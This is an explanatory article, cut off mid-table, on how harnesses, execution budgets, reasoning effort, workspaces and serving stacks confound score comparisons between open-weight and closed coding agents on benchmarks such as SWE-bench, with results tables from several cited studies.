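# Comparing Open-Weight and Closed Coding Agents Fairly: Budgets, Tools, Workspaces and Reasoning Effort

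## What a coding agent's score measures

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code to complete a programming task. Researchers and companies compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming tasks with automatic tests. The usual score is the percentage of tasks whose tests pass. The best-known family of these benchmarks began with SWE-bench, whose tasks come from problems reported in open-source projects. SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked subset of 500 tasks.

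Many readers of these scores want to compare open-weight models with closed ones. An open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* defines the term the same way. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, stays on the computers of its developer or a licensed host, and customers use it over the network. People deciding which model to run want to know whether the open ones have caught up, and they usually get the answer as a difference between two percentages. But each percentage measures a model together with much of the setup around it.

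### One trial, from task to grade

Each task in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an instruction, which states the problem and the requirements, and a container, an isolated computing environment that holds the project's code as it stood before the fix. The task also includes a reference solution and a set of tests, which the agent doesn't see. In one task, the agent has to extend vuls, an open-source security scanner, to list the applications installed on a Mac.

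The harness is the program that carries messages between the model and this environment. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's harness, does this. Codex first assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, a note on file permissions and network access, the current directory, and finally the user's request. The model returns either a closing message or a request for a tool. In Bolin's example, the model requests a shell command that prints a project's README file. Codex runs the command, adds the request and its output to the end of the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

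The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool or when it reaches a limit. Dan and colleagues allow 50 minutes per task and grade whatever the agent has written by then. They save its changes as a patch, apply the patch to a fresh copy of the container, and run the hidden tests there. The agent must pass tests that failed before the fix without breaking tests that already passed. Its closing message does not affect the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the similar example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

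In the vuls task, a hidden test supplies an application called Sample.app whose display name cannot be read, and requires the answer "Sample". The original instruction did not say to drop the .app suffix, and no agent setup passed. After the benchmark's maintainers added this rule to the instruction, all five systems they checked solved the task.

Most of the terms defined here follow *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026). A step is one call to the model. A trial is one attempt at one task, a run is one pass over the whole task set, and a rerun repeats a run with nothing changed. A task flips if it passes in one run and fails in another, and the flip rate of two runs is the share of tasks that flip between them. A point is one percentage point of pass rate.

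### The conditions around the model

The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, supplies the system prompt and tools, manages the conversation history and applies the stopping rules. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and splits the harness into six parts: what it lets the model observe, how it builds the context, the control loop, the permitted actions, the stored state, and the checks on the work. Harnesses differ in all of these. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 harnesses and found that they give the model between 0 and 37 tools. mini-SWE-agent, a popular minimal harness, offers one tool, a command line.

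An execution budget limits a run in steps, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time or money. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation, for instance, allows 2 million tokens of new input and output, plus 20 million tokens of earlier text reread from a cache. A model that passes either limit has to submit its work as it stands.

Reasoning effort is a setting, often low, medium or high, that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that changing this setting can affect the quality of the work even when the model's name and the agent's code stay the same. Agents left at their defaults can run at different settings. According to *Skill Roulette* (2026), the default on October 10, 2026 was medium for Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and low for GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex.

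The workspace is everything the agent starts with: the container, files, installed packages, repository history, instructions and network access. If the history contains the later fix, or the agent can reach the site that hosts it, the agent can look up the answer.

Finally, a score reflects the serving stack, meaning the hardware, inference software, numerical precision and prompt template used to run the model. Liu and Han ran two open Qwen models on their own machines at 16-bit precision with vLLM, a widely used inference program, and called DeepSeek's models through DeepSeek's service. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls this kind of choice "model access" and treats it as a source of error separate from the benchmark's own setup. Epoch AI also tested the open model GLM-4.6 on a set of science questions through 15 providers, and the scores varied noticeably between providers, according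 to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

### Why the conditions follow the open/closed divide

These conditions tend to come in bundles, although a tester could in principle assign them at random. Anthropic and OpenAI each ship a harness with their models and run the models on servers they control or license, so the easiest way to test a closed model is to test the whole package. Moving a closed model to another harness takes extra software. To run GPT-6.1 Sol in Claude Code and Sonnet 5.5 in Codex, *Skill Roulette* had to use an intermediary service that translated between the two companies' protocols. An open-weight model can run almost anywhere, and testers usually run it in a general-purpose harness on a server they own or rent.

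Some harnesses may also suit a model better than others for reasons a tester cannot see. Gorinova and colleagues note that a developer may have trained a model under particular conventions for using tools, which would affect how well a harness suits it before the model reasons about any task.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is an example of this bundling. Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in their native harnesses, the ones their developers ship, and ran the open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, with effort settings that ranged from "high" to "max". They disclose this and attribute each score to a "system" of model, effort and harness. Some closed models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Haiku 5.5, also ran in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek has its own command-line harness, and Codex is open source and can send requests to any server that implements the right interface. The bundling is therefore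 mostly a matter of habit and convenience, and testers can avoid it.

### The gap as a sum

When two agents differ in several ways at once, it helps to write the difference between their scores as a sum:

observed gap = model difference + harness + budget + effort + workspace + serving + interactions + chance

The terms need exact definitions, or the line is only a slogan. Let S(m, c) be the pass rate that model m would average over very many runs under conditions c. The closed agent is model A under conditions a, and the open agent is model B under conditions b. Take the open agent as the starting point. Then:

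- The model difference is S(A, b) − S(B, b), the change from swapping in the closed model and touching nothing else.
- The effort term is the change in the open model's score when it gets the closed agent's effort setting and keeps its other conditions. The harness, budget, workspace and serving terms work the same way, one at a time.
- Interactions are whatever remains of S(A, a) − S(B, b) once those terms are subtracted.
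- Chance is the distance between the gap in the runs that actually took place and S(A, a) − S(B, b).

The sum is true by definition, but its terms are hard to measure. Most published comparisons measure none of them, because they run each agent once under its own conditions. Estimates of the harness term alone range from under 1 point to nearly 48 points. The lowest comes from Dan and colleagues' tests of GLM-5.3 across three harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the highest, for o4-mini, among the results it collects.

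Zhang and colleagues use a related decomposition. They divide the spread of scores over many pairings of model and harness into a part due to models, a part due to harnesses and a part due to the interaction between the two. In their example of an interaction, a harness that makes the model check its own work should raise the score of a model that is often confidently wrong more than the score of a cautious one.

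Experiments also show interactions. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent operate specialist scientific models. They varied the agent's instructions, reasoning, self-checking, time limit and underlying model in every combination, with five runs of each. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it. The four tasks come from astronomy and genomics, so the effect sizes may not carry over to software repair, but similar interactions probably occur there. If they are large, starting the calculation from the closed agent's conditions gives a different value for the model difference, and both values are correct.

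### An invented example

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks. The closed agent runs in its developer's harness at high reasoning effort, with two hours per task, and passes 355 tasks, or 71%. The open agent runs in a general harness at medium reasoning effort, with 30 minutes per task, and passes 325, or 65%. The reported result would be a 6-point lead for the closed model.

A careful tester now runs the open agent again, changing its effort and its time limit separately and then together. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that chance plays no part. The open agent's pass rates are:

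| | 30 minutes per task | 2 hours per task |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | 65% | 66% |
| High effort | 68% | 70% |

Raising the effort alone adds 3 points, and extending the time limit alone adds 1. Doing both adds 5, one more than the sum of the separate gains. The extra point is an interaction effect. The model reasons for longer at high effort, so more trials reach the 30-minute limit and extending it helps more. With effort and time limit equal, the scores are 71% and 70%, which shrinks the gap from 6 points to 1.

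The last point of difference doesn't yet measure the two models either. The harnesses and servers still differ, and on a real benchmark chance could also explain the gap, since 1 point is only five tasks. The general harness may even make the open model look better than it is, in which case the true difference is larger.

The 5 points that disappeared are a spurious separation, a score gap credited to the models but caused by unequal conditions or chance. The same kind of error can also hide a real gap. If the closed agent had run at a low default effort and scored 66%, while the open agent had high effort and two hours, the open model would have appeared to lead by 4 points, even though it trails by 1 at equal effort. Effort settings differed in this direction in Dan and colleagues' results, where the open-weight Kimi K3 ran at "max" and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra at "high". Someone who suspects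 that a comparison is unfair therefore can't assume which side it favoured.

### Comparing models and comparing products

The remedy is a unified generation protocol, one written set of conditions under which every compared agent produces its work. Most of the inequalities above arise during generation, the stage before grading. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games, uses a similar term, "Generation Protocol", as a section heading. Each agent receives a written brief with no template, prescribed engine or ready-made artwork, and works in Claude Code under its default configuration for a single session. The paper argues that, without task-specific scaffolding, the finished game reflects the agent's intrinsic capability. That claim is reasonable for the agent but too strong for the model, because Claude Code is itself a harness and a default effort level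 is still a setting.

What the protocol should hold equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. A tester who wants to know which model is stronger needs the harness, budget, effort, workspace and serving to favour neither side. When the question is which product is better to use, the benefit of a good harness belongs in the score, because a customer who pays for a closed model gets the developer's harness with it. SWE-bench keeps separate rankings for the two purposes. Its full leaderboard compares arbitrary systems, while its "Bash Only" leaderboard runs every language model in mini-SWE-agent to make the models easier to compare.

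Readers go wrong when they use a number from one kind of ranking to answer the other question. Zhang and colleagues observe that people read the same score as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress and a property of the agent, and argue that only the last reading is well defined. Gorinova and colleagues make much the same point about two leaderboard entries run in unspecified harnesses: "comparing two such numbers is comparing two systems, not two models."

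In a product comparison, both agents should still face the same tasks and hidden tests, neither should be able to look up the fix, and the budget should be set in something customers care about, such as money or waiting time. Open-weight models are harder to compare because there is often no single product to test. The customer chooses the harness and the server, and the same model may do well with one combination and badly with another. Anyone claiming that an open-weight model is the better buy therefore has to specify the harness and server.

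## How tools and harnesses change a score

Studies disagree widely about how much the harness matters, and both the small and the large effects they report can be real. A strong model usually scores about the same in one well-made harness as in another. Large effects tend to appear when a harness doesn't suit a particular model or doesn't connect properly to the benchmark.

### What differs between harnesses

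mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell, so the model reads a file with a command such as `cat`, searches with `grep`, and changes a file by writing a short script. Claude Code adds separate Read, Edit and Write tools, and OpenCode, a popular open-source harness, also has dedicated search tools. A shell can do almost everything these tools do. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, name editing as the one exception, because Claude Code's Edit tool replaces an exact piece of text in a single call, which is awkward to express as a shell command. In Codex, the model edits files by submitting a structured patch.

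Tools also have their own limits. In tests by Dan and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent killed any command that ran longer than 30 seconds, so the model had to run a long test suite in the background and wait for it. OpenCode had no such limit.

The system prompt and the tool definitions form a preamble that the harness sends with every step. Liu and Han estimate it at about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The prompt can even depend on the model. OpenCode chooses its system prompt by matching the model's name against a set of patterns, so two models in the same harness may work under different instructions. (All the models in Liu and Han's study matched the default.)

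When a conversation outgrows the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, Claude Code and OpenCode compact it much as Codex does, by shortening or dropping its older parts. mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, so a trial ends when the window is full. This ended 11 of 45 trials on hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model that Liu and Han served with a 131,000-token window. Claude Code and OpenCode each lost at most one trial this way. Between them, they solved only 3 of the 11 tasks, so the lack of compaction hurt mini-SWE-agent's score less than the 11 lost trials suggest.

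Compaction can also do harm. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a lightweight harness called Nanobot. In 38 of them, the harness had replaced tool results with compaction notices before the model saw the results. In one run, the model kept rereading small pieces of source code and didn't write its first change until its 46th request.

How much compaction matters probably depends on the size of the context window. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of managing the history at four window sizes, and found that these methods let trials run longer without changing the agent's behaviour much. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Lewis in which a context-management package nearly doubled a small model's score in a window of only 20,000 tokens.

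Harnesses also respond differently when a single reply reaches its maximum length. Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not, so a trial can end there with no code written.

Finally, an adapter must connect the harness to the benchmark. It starts the harness in the right directory, passes on the task and collects the changed files. A second adapter may connect the harness to another vendor's model. Claude Code uses Anthropic's message format, so Liu and Han ran other vendors' models behind a compatibility layer. For HY4-Preview, one of those models, the layer had to move system messages that Claude Code sends mid-conversation into the preceding user message. Settings can also fail to take effect. Claude Code sent a reasoning-effort value with every request to the Qwen models, but the inference server ignored it. This made no difference here because the value matched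 the models' default.

### Swapping whole harnesses

Liu and Han's study is the best available test of how tools and harnesses change a score, mainly because they reran their agents, while earlier studies mostly ran each combination of model and harness once. A model's output is partly random, so the same agent passes somewhat different tasks on each run. A difference between two harnesses therefore means little until it is compared with the difference between two runs of the same harness.

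They put seven models through Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, with no internet access and a limit of 300 steps. They divided the tasks into hard45, the 45 tasks that human annotators had estimated at an hour or more of work, and pool447, the other 447 usable tasks, of which 445 could be scored. All seven models attempted hard45, and four attempted pool447. Every model had at least one rerun, and five of the seven had reruns in all three harnesses. In this table of their results, each number is one run:

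| Task set | Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool447, pass rate | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| hard45, tasks passed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
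| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| | HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

On pool447, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, the heaviest and lightest of the three harnesses, differ by an average of 0.2 points over the four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The observed gap on any single model is at most 2 points, and the data rule out a true gap larger than 5 points.

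OpenCode is less predictable. With Qwen3.8-27B on pool447, it trails the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, a deficit associated with replies being cut off at the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on hard45, it leads mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. That lead amounts to only six or seven tasks, its 90% interval runs from 7 to 23 points, and it is the largest of 21 comparisons on hard45, so it probably overstates the true difference. On pool447, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does almost equally well in both harnesses. Liu and Han conclude that a harness difference measured with one model, or even on one task set, can't be generalized to another.

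The reruns prevented at least one false finding. In the first round, HY4-Preview passed 26 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 21 in OpenCode, a gap of 11 percentage points. In the second round, it passed 24 in every harness. Overall, switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same harness did. Agents also edited much the same source files when the harness changed, but detectably different ones when the model changed.

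Liu and Han repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two benchmarks outside software repair. On spreadsheet editing, all the harnesses scored within 2 points of each other. On data analysis, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

Dan and colleagues' harness study of SWE-Bench Pro V2 uses larger open-weight models and harder-to-game tasks, and it finds a similar pattern. They ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling at their highest thinking settings in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another harness with separate read, search and edit tools. Each model had a window of 1 million tokens and the benchmark's usual time limit. The table gives the share of all 642 tasks passed, then the number passed among the 51 hardest:

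| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread over 642 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6%, 43 | 96.6%, 44 | 96.4%, 44 | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5%, 45 | 96.0%, 41 | 97.7%, 45 | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9%, 29 | 84.1%, 21 | 91.6%, 32 | 7.5 points |

The 30-second limit on commands seems to have hurt GLM-5.3's results only slightly, although testing and building took up 30 to 58% of its working time. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, did clearly worse in Pi than in the other two harnesses.

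Harness effects look small in this study partly because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 pass nearly every task, which leaves a harness only a few points to add or remove. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling's range across harnesses widens to 11 tasks, or 22 points, while GLM-5.3's stays at one task. Each combination had only one counted attempt per task, so it is impossible to tell whether Kimi K3 would lose the same four hard tasks in Pi again.

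Part of Kimi K3's spread comes from a version mismatch in Node, a program that runs JavaScript. Pi and OpenCode put a different version in the agent's path from the one the grader uses. In some trials the agent rebuilt a component with its own version, and the grader then crashed on it. This happened to Kimi K3 five times in Pi and twice in OpenCode. The mismatch may therefore explain about three of the 11 tasks separating the two harnesses.

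### Taking tools away

A bare shell surprisingly does as well as a product with typed tools and a long prompt, though two years earlier it did not. In 2024, SWE-agent's developers found that the purpose-built tools in their early harness added 10.7 points on SWE-bench over a plain shell. Yang and colleagues contrast this with mini-SWE-agent, which later passed more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified with only a shell. The two results used different models and different tasks, so they can't prove that better models made the tools unnecessary. Removing the tools from a current agent is a more direct test.

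Yang and colleagues did this in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent worked with one of three tool sets. The first was its default set. The second removed the file-editing tools and kept the shell and the tools for reading and searching. The third replaced everything with a single tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python or shell code in a session that persists between calls. The agents attempted 100 repair tasks from SWE-bench and 93 computation tasks, three times each with every tool set. This table compares the single-tool version with the cheaper of the other two:

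| Agent and tasks | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, computation | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Codex, computation | +2.5 points | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Claude Code, repair | −1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Codex, repair | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the changes in pass rate is statistically significant. The effect on cost depends on how each agent uses the tool. On repair tasks, Claude Code had to write a Python script for every edit, and its output grew by 40%, with the largest increases on the tasks that needed the most editing. Codex combined several operations in one script, making 17 tool calls per run instead of 23, and limited how much text each call returned. The Codex results are slightly less certain because its patch tool can't be turned off, so Yang and colleagues had to tell the model not to use it. According to their logs,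 it almost always complied.

Liu and Han made similar cuts to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 on hard45. Three unmodified runs passed 36, 35 and 35 of the 45 tasks. Without the editing tools, two runs passed 36 and 37. Without the shell, the model couldn't run tests or any other commands, but it still passed 34. A release of Claude Code from a year earlier also passed 34. These results make it unlikely that the exact choice of tools changes the score of a model this strong by 10 points. But 45 tasks can reveal only large effects, so the runs don't rule out a smaller benefit from the shell. Liu and Han report that Fan and colleagues' component study also found that capable models did as well with only a shell, and at lower cost.

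### Where the large spreads come from

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest documented effect of an adapter. It studies general-purpose harnesses such as OpenClaw, which were built for assistant work in many applications rather than specifically for repairing code. SWE-bench needs a patch it can apply to the project, but these harnesses might finish with a chat message, a JSON object or nothing at all. With the open-weight model GLM 5.1, the agent passed 19.3% of 350 tasks using a minimal adapter and 71.2% using the full adapter. Both results are averages over three runs, so chance doesn't explain the difference. (Liu and Han cite slightly different figures for the same comparison, 19.1% and 73.4%.)

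The minimal adapter's patches failed to apply in 69% of tasks, compared with less than 1.5% for the full adapter. The full adapter ignores the agent's final message and instead compares the repository with its original state, removes files that are not part of the solution, and submits the difference. The 52-point difference in scores therefore comes from a fault in how the test was connected, and has little to do with how well the harness helps a model write code.

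With every harness properly connected, the spread was much smaller. GLM 5.1 scored from 62.9% to 73.1% across seven harnesses. The two lowest scores came from GenericAgent and an automatically modified version of it, and the other five were within 4.4 points of one another. Qwen 3.6-flash, a weaker model, varied more, from 38.5% in GenericAgent to 62.8% in Hermes Agent. Zheng and colleagues averaged repeated runs here too, so this 24-point gap looks like a real mismatch between the model and the harness.

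Harness-Bench contains an even larger mismatch, and in this case Yao and colleagues found much of the cause. They ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, including business operations and software engineering, and gave partial credit for each completed part. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points.

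Goose gives the model a shell and a tool for reading images, but no tool for reading text files. In the 261 Qwen runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, 68 of them to `read` or `read_file`. Other models that had the same problem opened the file through the shell. Qwen often failed to recover, and even when it got the information, it sometimes failed to turn its plan into finished files.

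The gap between an open-weight and a closed model can depend heavily on the harness, even when both models run in the same one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.0 in OpenCode and 71.5 in Goose, but its lead over Qwen3.8-27B was 6 points in OpenCode and 46 in Goose.

Most of the other gaps in Harness-Bench are less dramatic than they seem. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness only once, so the best and worst of the seven harnesses would differ by several points even if all seven were equally good. Nanobot also scored lowest with six of the ten models. Without Nanobot and Goose, the range is below 7 points for every model except Kimi K3, which scored 60.0 in Claude Code and 69.5 in OpenCode. Liu and Han quote a spread of 23.8 points from a version of the study with six harnesses. In the version with seven, the harnesses' overall averages range from 59.7 to 66.3.

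The smaller studies don't explain away one result in Harness-Bench. When Yao and colleagues counted only tasks with full credit, GLM-5.3's score ranged from 22.3% in Codex to 35.8% in OpenCode, whereas it hardly varied between harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Some of that 13.5-point difference is probably chance. But Harness-Bench tasks also require several outputs that must agree with one another, and leaving out one loses full credit. Harnesses may well matter more for that kind of work than for repairing a single, clearly described fault.

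Score differences on public leaderboards are harder to interpret because the submissions weren't designed as experiments. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed submissions to SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2025. For models that appeared in at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine harnesses, and its scores spanned 29.8 points. The ranking of the harnesses also changed with the model.

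These submissions differ in much more than the harness. Each team chose its own settings, put in a different amount of work, and may have tuned its harness to one model. Even repeat submissions that named the same harness and model differed by a median of 5.4 points, and one set of three solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Chance alone would not produce differences that large, so the team presumably changed the harness but kept its name. The models were also older and would have needed more help from their tools. The 29.8 points are a fair description of that leaderboard, but a poor prediction of how much a current model's score would change if someone moved it from one good harness to another.

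Long sessions are a better reason to doubt that harness effects have become small. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build a web server and then revise it through up to 100 rounds of requests, ending the session at the first failure. Without feedback from the tests, GLM-5 completed an average of 6.2 rounds in a version of mini-SWE-agent with compaction added, and 1.8 in OpenHands, another open-source harness. If all rounds were equally difficult, those averages would correspond to success rates of about 86% and 64% per round, so the unusual scoring doesn't fully explain the gap. The weakest models failed almost immediately in every harness. GLM-5 is older than GLM-5.3, and a newer model might do better in OpenHands. Still, single-task benchmarks can't rule out large harness effects over many rounds of work.

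A harness can also hide a difference between models by doing the hard part of the task itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-extraction benchmark in which the harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the models had to do this work themselves and the grader checked their answers against the true data, scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. Coding harnesses leave much more to the model, but one that plans the work or repeats failed attempts could narrow a real gap between models in the same way.

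### Similar scores, different token counts

Two harnesses can produce the same pass rate but use very different numbers of tokens. In Dan and colleagues' study, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a far larger difference between harnesses in token use than in pass rates. The study ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks, with 15 minutes for each task. Pass rates in the three harnesses were 48%, 50% and 50% respectively with Qwen, and 38%, 46% and 46% with MiniMax. The 8-point gap with MiniMax may be due to chance, since its uncertainty interval reaches zero. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1.15 million against 28,000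 with Qwen).

The 40-fold figure is probably wrong as a measure of what the models processed. At a pass rate of 48%, 28,000 tokens per solved task means about 13,500 per trial. Goose took 18 turns per trial, so that is about 750 tokens per turn. The preamble alone is longer than that in mini-SWE-agent, the leanest harness Liu and Han measured, and a harness normally also resends the conversation with each call. Vats and Golev note that Goose reports only a combined total for input and output, and they consider the ratio robust to this. It seems more likely that Goose's total leaves out most of the repeated input. In Harness-Bench, where Yao and colleagues counted all input and output tokens, Goose averaged 249,000 per task and OpenCode 331,000.

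The turn limits also differed. Goose and OpenHands had to stop after 40 turns, but OpenCode had no limit, and between 12% and 29% of its trials went past 40. The extra turns can't explain a 40-fold difference in tokens, though they may have raised OpenCode's pass rate slightly.

### Which differences to fix

For a strong model on ordinary repair tasks, differences in the number of tools, the edit format and the length of the system prompt together usually change the pass rate by 2 points or less. A tester can mostly ignore them when two models are 10 points apart, but they could explain a 2-point gap.

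Other differences can make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability to program, and a tester should remove them before comparing any scores:

- The benchmark's own code should collect every agent's changes from the repository in the same way. If more than a few patches fail to apply, the adapter needs repair.
- Every program that a harness relies on has to work inside the container. OpenCode downloads its search program, ripgrep, when it first needs it, and this fails without internet access. Liu and Han installed it in advance. On one model, the version without it scored 11 points lower on hard45, though with only 45 tasks much of that could be chance. The agent and the grader should also use the same versions of compilers and runtimes, which would have prevented the Node crashes.
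- The context window should be the same size for each harness, and the history should be compacted at about the same point. Liu and Han set Claude Code to compact the Qwen models' history at about 78,000 tokens, because OpenCode did so. If one harness has no compaction, the tester should report how many trials ended because the window was full.
- The tester should search the logs for calls to tools that don't exist and for replies that end in the middle of a thought. Both are easy to count, and both accompanied large losses for Qwen3.8-27B.

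These checks matter most for small and mid-sized models. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, and the weakest model in Dan and colleagues' study also varied most. Many of the open-weight models that people can run on their own machines are small or mid-sized, so a badly fitting harness will often make them look further behind closed models than they are. Running such a model in a second harness is an easy way to check for this.

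## One shared harness or each model's own

Even when every harness connects properly to the benchmark, a tester still has to decide which model runs in which harness. In a shared-harness design, all models run in the same harness. In a native design, each model runs in the harness its developer ships. In a crossed design, every model runs in each of several harnesses.

The designs can give different answers because a model may do better in its native harness than in the shared one. Call that difference, in points, the model's home advantage. For a closed model A and an open-weight model B, with everything else equal:

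native gap = shared gap + A's home advantage − B's home advantage

If both models score 3 points higher in their own harnesses than in the shared one, the gap between them is the same in both designs. If model A gains 6 points and model B gains none, A's lead is 6 points larger when each model uses its own harness.

The best argument for a shared harness is that differences in tools or prompt can't explain the gap between two models when both are the same. It also takes less work, since the tester has only one adapter to check. A native design, in which each model runs in its own harness, shows what customers get and doesn't penalise a model for lacking the tools its developer trained it to use. A crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness, shows whether the result depends on the harness, but the number of runs multiplies quickly. Three models in three harnesses, with three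 runs of each pairing, make 27 runs.

### How training ties a model to a harness

A common way to turn an open-weight model into a coding agent is to collect transcripts of another agent solving tasks in one harness, keep the successful ones, and train the model to reproduce them. The model learns something about fixing bugs, but it also learns the name and arguments of the tool that opens files, how to format the request, and when to plan or run tests. In another harness, the same request may name a tool that doesn't exist or use a format the harness can't parse.

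Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, report that the main public collections of such transcripts come almost entirely from OpenHands. They tested fine-tuned models of about 30 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses, along with the base models from which their developers had started. The table shows two of the fine-tuned models, both trained on OpenHands transcripts:

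| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 14.0% | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B (fine-tuned) | 49.7% | 20.4% | 46.0% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 8.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B (fine-tuned) | 52.6% | 37.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% |

The Nebius model scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. Liu and Han cite this as the largest loss for such models, but SWE-Lego loses 44 points in OpenCode. OpenCode can't parse SWE-Lego's tool calls, so most of SWE-Lego's trials there contain no usable action.

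Fine-tuning explains only part of the drops, though Thangarajah and colleagues attribute them to it because the base models vary less. The Nebius model's base also loses 11 points between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, so only about 18 of the fine-tuned model's 29 lost points can be attributed to training. Qwen3-32B loses 21 points in the same switch, more than the 15 its fine-tuned version loses, so mini-SWE-agent seems to be hard for these models with or without fine-tuning. Three of the four OpenHands scores in the table (all but Qwen3-32B's) are also previously reported figures rather than new runs, so conditions other than the harness may have differed.

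Training a model in more harnesses should make it less dependent on any one of them. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), attributes the model's steady results across harnesses to varied tool formats in training. But variety alone may not be enough. Another model that Thangarajah and colleagues tested was trained on transcripts in many formats, yet it scored 50.8% in Claude Code and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

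The training method matters too. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model in a harness that neither had seen in training. The version fine-tuned on transcripts produced a valid submission 17.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the version trained with the paper's own method, which also used a single harness.

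### Measuring the home advantage

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) measured how much two closed models benefit from running in their own developers' harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and both also ran in deepagents, an open-source harness that works with many providers. The 80 tasks, drawn from a private collection, were 61 changes to a company's own repositories and 19 contest problems published after the models' documented training cutoffs. Each model attempted every task twice in each of its two harnesses.

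| Model and tasks | Native | deepagents | Home advantage (points) | 95% interval |
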